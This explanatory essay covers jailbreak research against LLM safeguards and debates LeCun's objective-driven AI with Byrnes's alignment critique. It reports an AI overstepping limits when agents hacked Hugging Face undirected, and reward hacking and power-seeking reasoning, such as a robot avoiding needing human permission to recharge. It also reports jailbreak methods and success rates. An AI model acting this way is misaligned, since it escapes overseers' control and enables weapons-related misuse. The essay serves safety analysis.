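Later testing showed that attackers could split a request into harmless-looking pieces or get the model to disguise its answer, which a classifier that saw only the answer could miss. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. They counted an attack as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 2 serious attacks in 226,000 attempts on the new design, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the old one. The new rate is less than half the old one, but with so few successes the difference could be due to chance. The new classifier also cost about 50% more to run.

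The version Anthropic announced in January 2026 uses less computation by checking exchanges in two stages. A probe, a very simple classifier, screens every exchange using numbers that Claude has already computed while writing the answer. Only the suspicious exchanges go on to a larger classifier. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1%. In a month of tests, the system would have refused 0.05% of production traffic. In over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious attack but no universal jailbreak.

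How reassuring that is depends on who tested the system. Anthropic's paid testers also found no universal jailbreak in an intermediate version, which had two stages but no probe. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks in it, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

In December 2025 LeCun objected that filtering a model's outputs is "ridiculously expensive". He meant systems that generate many candidate answers and select among them. He has a point about those, since writing ten candidates takes about ten times as much computing as writing one. A safeguard classifier checks only one answer, so it adds far less computing, which Anthropic measured at 23.7% and later 1%. It also does much less than those systems, because it can stop an answer that gives away weapons knowledge but can't pick out a stranger's correct birthday.

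### What it costs to break a model

Anthropic ran these tests on its own product. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested the safeguards of several companies and found universal jailbreaks in every system it tried. Jailbreaking has become harder in some cases. An expert needed 10 minutes and a publicly known trick to get help with biological misuse from one leading model, but needed over seven hours and a new attack to get it from another released six months later.

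Biological misuse is one of the best defended topics, and defenses for other topics have changed much less. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, gives jailbreak times of about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Safeguards are least effective for open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. Users can switch off any classifier and cheaply remove the training to refuse, and the developer can't recall the copies.

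The institute's data offer little support for the hope that models will outgrow jailbreaks as they get better at unfamiliar questions. The institute compared models' scores on a graduate-level science test with their resistance to attacks from a public contest, and capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). It attributes the differences mostly to the effort that companies put into their defences.

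For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. It then estimated what an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5, or $24 for hacking alone, and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI estimates that breaking either of them in this way would cost more than $14,000.

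That last figure assumes a low-effort attacker who uses only this toolkit, and FAR.AI held some attacks back. Other people had already jailbroken both model families. Schneier on Security published *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* in June 2026, and the news site Forkast reports that the US government disabled Fable 5 that month because of jailbreaks and lifted the controls on 1 July. The security company Penligent reports that, according to OpenAI's safety documentation, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

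Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single attempt succeeds. Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to break AI models without knowing which model they are facing. In its November 2026 contest, which included 24 models, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 230 attempts on GPT-6.1 Terra and about six on Nemotron. These are individual successes, which are much easier to get than universal jailbreaks, so the rates can't be converted into FAR.AI's dollar figures or the institute's figures in hours.

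Gray Swan also runs its own tests with jailbreak attacks that seek help with weapons. The attacks succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in 1.4% of chemical weapons attempts and 2.9% of biological weapons attempts. Against Gemini 4 Neon, released the same month, they succeeded in 5.7% and 6.2% respectively.

Automated search has defeated strongly defended systems too, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in February 2026.

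Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it learns of it, but that researchers keep finding new ones, as LeCun would predict. Yet Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, has become less pessimistic about defence. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes him as having been "fairly bearish" about it until recently.

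Defences that sometimes fail may still be useful because they buy time. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay the point at which dangerous help becomes cheap and widely available, and that society can use the delay to prepare. On this view, the severity of a jailbreak matters more than its existence. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability an attacker gains, how broadly the method works and how easy it is to use. Such grades would help to separate a model that anyone can break for $58 from one that has so far taken experts many hours, though no test has yet shown that any model is unbreakable.

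## LeCun's proposed replacement and the reply from alignment researchers

Later in the same episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman asked LeCun about people who fear that AI will escape human control. LeCun rejected most of their reasoning but said "they're right" that LLMs are not controllable.

People who worry about AI safety had been making this complaint since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. OpenAI had worked hard to train it to refuse certain requests, and users quickly found ways round the training. These critics argued that if a leading company couldn't control what a chatbot said, nobody should count on the same methods for something more powerful.

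In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) separated the weaknesses of RLHF that better practice could fix from those that any version of it would have. One weakness in the second group resembles LeCun's long tail. Even if every reward in training was correct, a model can behave badly in use because it meets situations that differ from those in training. They were less pessimistic than LeCun about jailbreaks. They wrote that RLHF had not made models robust to jailbreaks, but they counted this among the weaknesses that better methods could address.

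The two sides disagree more about what to do. LeCun wants to replace LLMs and thinks safety will then be ordinary engineering. Casper and colleagues don't trust any single method, so they recommend "defense in depth", meaning several safeguards that fail in different ways. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superintelligent AI, is more pessimistic. Its *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* cites OpenAI's 2023 admission that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence".

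A future replacement does little to reassure these critics, because companies already sell systems they can't fully control and make each new one more capable. LeCun told Fridman that his alternative would take at least a decade and probably much more. By 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he thought human-level AI might be 5 to 10 years away.

### How objective-driven AI would work

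LeCun calls his alternative "objective-driven AI." It searches for an action whose predicted result is good enough and breaks none of the system's rules, rather than producing an answer token by token.

LeCun's example from December 2025 is a kitchen robot holding a knife. Suppose it has to chop vegetables while someone stands beside it. The robot generates many possible movements of its arm. A world model, a network that has learned the effects of actions, predicts where the knife, the vegetables and the person will be after each movement. A cost function scores each prediction, giving well-chopped vegetables a low score. Guardrails then eliminate every movement that would bring the blade too close to the person, however low its score, and the robot carries out the remaining movement with the lowest score.

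In symbols, if *s* is the present situation, *f* the world model and *C* the cost, the system looks for the actions *a* that

minimise *C*(*f*(*s*, *a*)), subject to *g*ᵢ(*f*(*s*, *a*)) ≤ 0 for every guardrail *i*

Here *g*ᵢ is positive whenever the predicted result breaks guardrail *i*. LeCun told Fridman that the world model needs only enough detail to plan the action.

LeCun says that such a system is safe "by construction". Fine-tuning an LLM to refuse makes a forbidden answer less likely, whereas this system checks its guardrails every time it acts, even in a kitchen unlike any in its training. This is an advantage because developers can write one rule about the distance between a blade and a body instead of providing an example for every kitchen.

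But the design guarantees only that the system won't choose an action it *predicts* will break a guardrail. If the world model is wrong about where the person will be, the system can still cut them without violating that guarantee.

The guarantee is even weaker if the guardrails are costs instead of strict limits. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun's 2022 paper laying out the architecture, describes a fixed "intrinsic cost" module that reduces all the system's basic drives to a single number. If that number is a sum, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh a penalty for harm. LeCun suggested in the paper that the cost should be high when the system is "wielding dangerous tools". Taken literally, this would discourage the kitchen robot from picking up the knife, so a designer would have to make the penalty small enough for the robot to cook but large enough to keep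 people safe.

### Byrnes's objection

The fullest reply comes from Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works on brain-inspired AI designs. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he accepts that the architecture might lead to powerful AI. He objects that nobody knows what to write in the cost module to make the AI controllable or make it care about people, and that LeCun's paper gives the problem only a few sentences.

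Some of the drives LeCun proposes could make control harder. He mentions hunger, pain and curiosity. For a robot, hunger might mean a low battery. A robot that predicts people will refuse to recharge it can lower its future cost by making sure it doesn't need their permission. Byrnes argues that removing hunger wouldn't help much, because a system whose goal is to design a better solar cell also has reason to stay switched on, gather resources and stop people from changing that goal. Alignment researchers call this tendency "instrumental convergence".

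LeCun's usual response is that AI systems won't want to dominate anyone. He told Fridman that such a desire has to be built in, as evolution built it into baboons but not orangutans. This doesn't address Byrnes's argument, in which the system seeks power only because power is useful for some other goal. LeCun could give a better answer by proposing a guardrail against resisting human control, but then somebody would have to define what counts as resisting.

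LeCun also suggests drives that favour people, such as pleasure at their joy and discomfort at their pain. The paper doesn't explain how to build them, so Byrnes considers a plausible method. People watch video from the robot's cameras and rate it from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. The developers train a network to predict the ratings, then freeze it and install it in the cost module.

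If the robot strapped people into beds and kept them on morphine and heroin drips, and they thanked it in their delirium, the network might give the scene the highest scores for joy, company and praise, and detect no pain. Byrnes says the design offers no strong reason to think the robot wouldn't do something like this, though he doesn't claim it certainly would.

This example also has a long tail, but of situations instead of prompts. The frozen network has to rate scenes that nobody labelled. Another network, which LeCun calls the critic, has to estimate the future cost of plans unlike any the robot has tried. Both networks and the world model learn from finite data. LeCun can't assume that they will generalise well to unfamiliar cases while arguing that LLMs don't.

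Searching for the best plan makes the errors more dangerous. Suppose a system compares a million plans, and its networks wrongly rate ten of them as better than every good plan. A random choice would almost never be one of the ten, but a system that always takes the top-rated plan will pick one every time. In a jailbreak, an attacker has to search for an input that the developers missed, but here the system's own planning does the searching.

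In a survey, Casper and colleagues collected evidence that this happens with learned rewards. In one experiment, people watched flat images of a simulated robot hand and rated its attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like grasping. LLMs trained against a reward model often start producing nonsense that scores well if developers leave out the penalty for diverging from the original model. They also cite a finding that such "reward hacking" becomes more likely as systems become more capable.

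These results are about training, whereas LeCun's system would search while it runs and use some handwritten cost functions. A handwritten cost function based on a force sensor has no training set, so no input can fall outside it. The evidence applies most directly to the cost functions the system has to learn.

One reader replied to Byrnes that mistakes might be less likely because the cost module would receive the world model's internal summary of a scene, not raw video. Byrnes conceded that this could ease one of the two problems. But people would then have to label summaries they can't read, and the summaries would keep changing as the world model learned, while LeCun wants the cost module never to change. Another suggestion in the discussion was to make the upper levels of the world model learn very slowly, perhaps changing little in five years, so that people could keep up. *H-JEPA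 might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), a separate reply, also proposes changing the architecture as a solution.

Byrnes sees some promise in penalizing unfamiliar plans, but he thinks the obvious versions of such a penalty would cripple the system's ability to learn and do research, which is what people want it for. In December 2025 he called for a research field of "reward function design", which suggests that he had not found the missing cost function. He was still working on the problem in 2026.

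### Where harm is easy to specify and where it isn't

In response to such worries, LeCun argues that guardrails can be simple, low-level constraints, and that developers will introduce the systems gradually and fix what goes wrong.

This is convincing for the knife. A designer can limit the blade's speed when anyone is within reach and keep it a set distance from skin. Cameras and sensors can measure both speed and distance, and engineers can test the robot with dummies before using it near people. Mistakes are still possible, for instance if the cameras don't recognise a child under a blanket as a person. The rules will also need exceptions, such as when someone asks the robot to hand over the knife. But the designers know what they are trying to prevent and can count how often they fail.

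In Byrnes's scenario of drugged patients, by contrast, the robot could strap people down gently without breaking any limit on speed, force or distance. A guardrail that prevented this would have to refer to consent or to what is good for people, and no sensor measures those. Designers could add a rule against restraining people or giving them drugs, but a hospital robot might have to do both.

The guardrails that LeCun offered Fridman have the same difficulty. One was to obey humans, and another was not to obey them if this would hurt other humans, "within limits". A system can apply these rules only if it can recognise every kind of hurt, including financial loss and bad advice, and determine where the limits are. People don't fully agree on this themselves. In three RLHF projects that Casper and colleagues cite, raters agreed with each other or with the researchers only 63% to 77% of the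 time.

An objective-driven chatbot would face the problem constantly, because most of the harm it could do comes from what its words mean. A guardrail against helping to build weapons has to recognise such help in any wording. Safeguard classifiers already do this for LLMs, but imperfectly. Planning might let the system find a better answer instead of just blocking a bad one, but it wouldn't make bad answers easier to recognise.

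### Jet engines

LeCun does not claim that anyone can prove such a system safe. He told Fridman that designing guardrails is "not going to be a simple issue", that the systems will sometimes do unexpected things because a guardrail was wrong, and that developers will then correct it. He compared this to jet engines, which he said became safe through decades of refinement rather than through a general principle, and he added that a better engine is also a safer one. He called it ridiculous to think that getting AI slightly wrong would kill everyone.

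Having conceded that people may correct guardrails one failure at a time, LeCun can't easily object in principle when LLM developers patch jailbreaks one at a time. He could answer that a corrected guardrail covers every situation it describes, while a patch covers only prompts like the one that failed. This answer is good in the knife case but weak for harms that a guardrail has to learn from examples.

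The analogy also works best when failures are visible and survivable, as when engineers see an engine overheat on a test stand. Byrnes worries about systems that behave well as a means to an end and stop when the situation changes, which testing could miss. He also fears that researchers will work out, and perhaps publish, how to build capable systems before anyone knows how to make them care about people. LeCun expects progress to be slow enough for corrections. He also told Fridman that if one AI goes rogue, well-behaved ones can act as police, but that helps only if somebody has already built well-behaved ones that are at least as capable.

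LeCun's recent comments on real failures fit his engineering view better than his case for replacing LLMs. In May 2026, according to French Tech Journal's summary, he explained on Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026) why he thinks LLMs are "intrinsically unsafe". Yet at the VivaTech conference in 2026 he dismissed warnings about AI and security. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he argued that email had brought spam and scams, and that people had fixed those too.

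In July OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone directing them to. LeCun told Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that such incidents were "totally preventable". He blamed "leaky" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain agents. On 12 October he again blamed flawed safeguards for recent agent incidents and said that better architecture and safety engineering could control the risk, according to the Chinese financial news article *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (金融界, 2026).

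LeCun can hold both views, since a system that nobody can control from the inside needs a strong sandbox. But if a better sandbox would have prevented the incidents, developers can make LLM agents much safer without replacing them. LeCun also told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". An objective-driven system would also do what it was asked, and Byrnes objects that people don't know how to ask for everything they want.

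### What AMI Labs has shown

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, a company he founded to build world models. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts its funding at $1.03 billion. He has continued to criticize LLMs. In April he told an audience that "AI sucks" and that human-like intelligence needs a new approach, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

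The company is betting on the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA predicts an abstract representation of what is missing from a video or comes next, rather than every pixel, so it can ignore details such as the texture of a carpet. For safety, the representation has to keep the information that the guardrails check. If a kitchen robot's world model discarded a small hand at the edge of the picture, the guardrails could not take the hand into account.

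Tech Times reported in June that preprints from researchers around LeCun supported JEPA's training target but showed that current models remain brittle. In September Michael Rabbat, the company's vice president of world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report.

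AMI Labs has worked with partners to explore manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors. In a factory, designers can state many of the dangers as limits on force, heat and distance. Software that advises doctors would be a harder test, because advice that relieves a patient's pain can later leave the patient dependent on a drug. AMI Labs does not appear to have published a safety test of an objective-driven system in either setting, or any attempt by outsiders to find situations where the system's guardrails fail.
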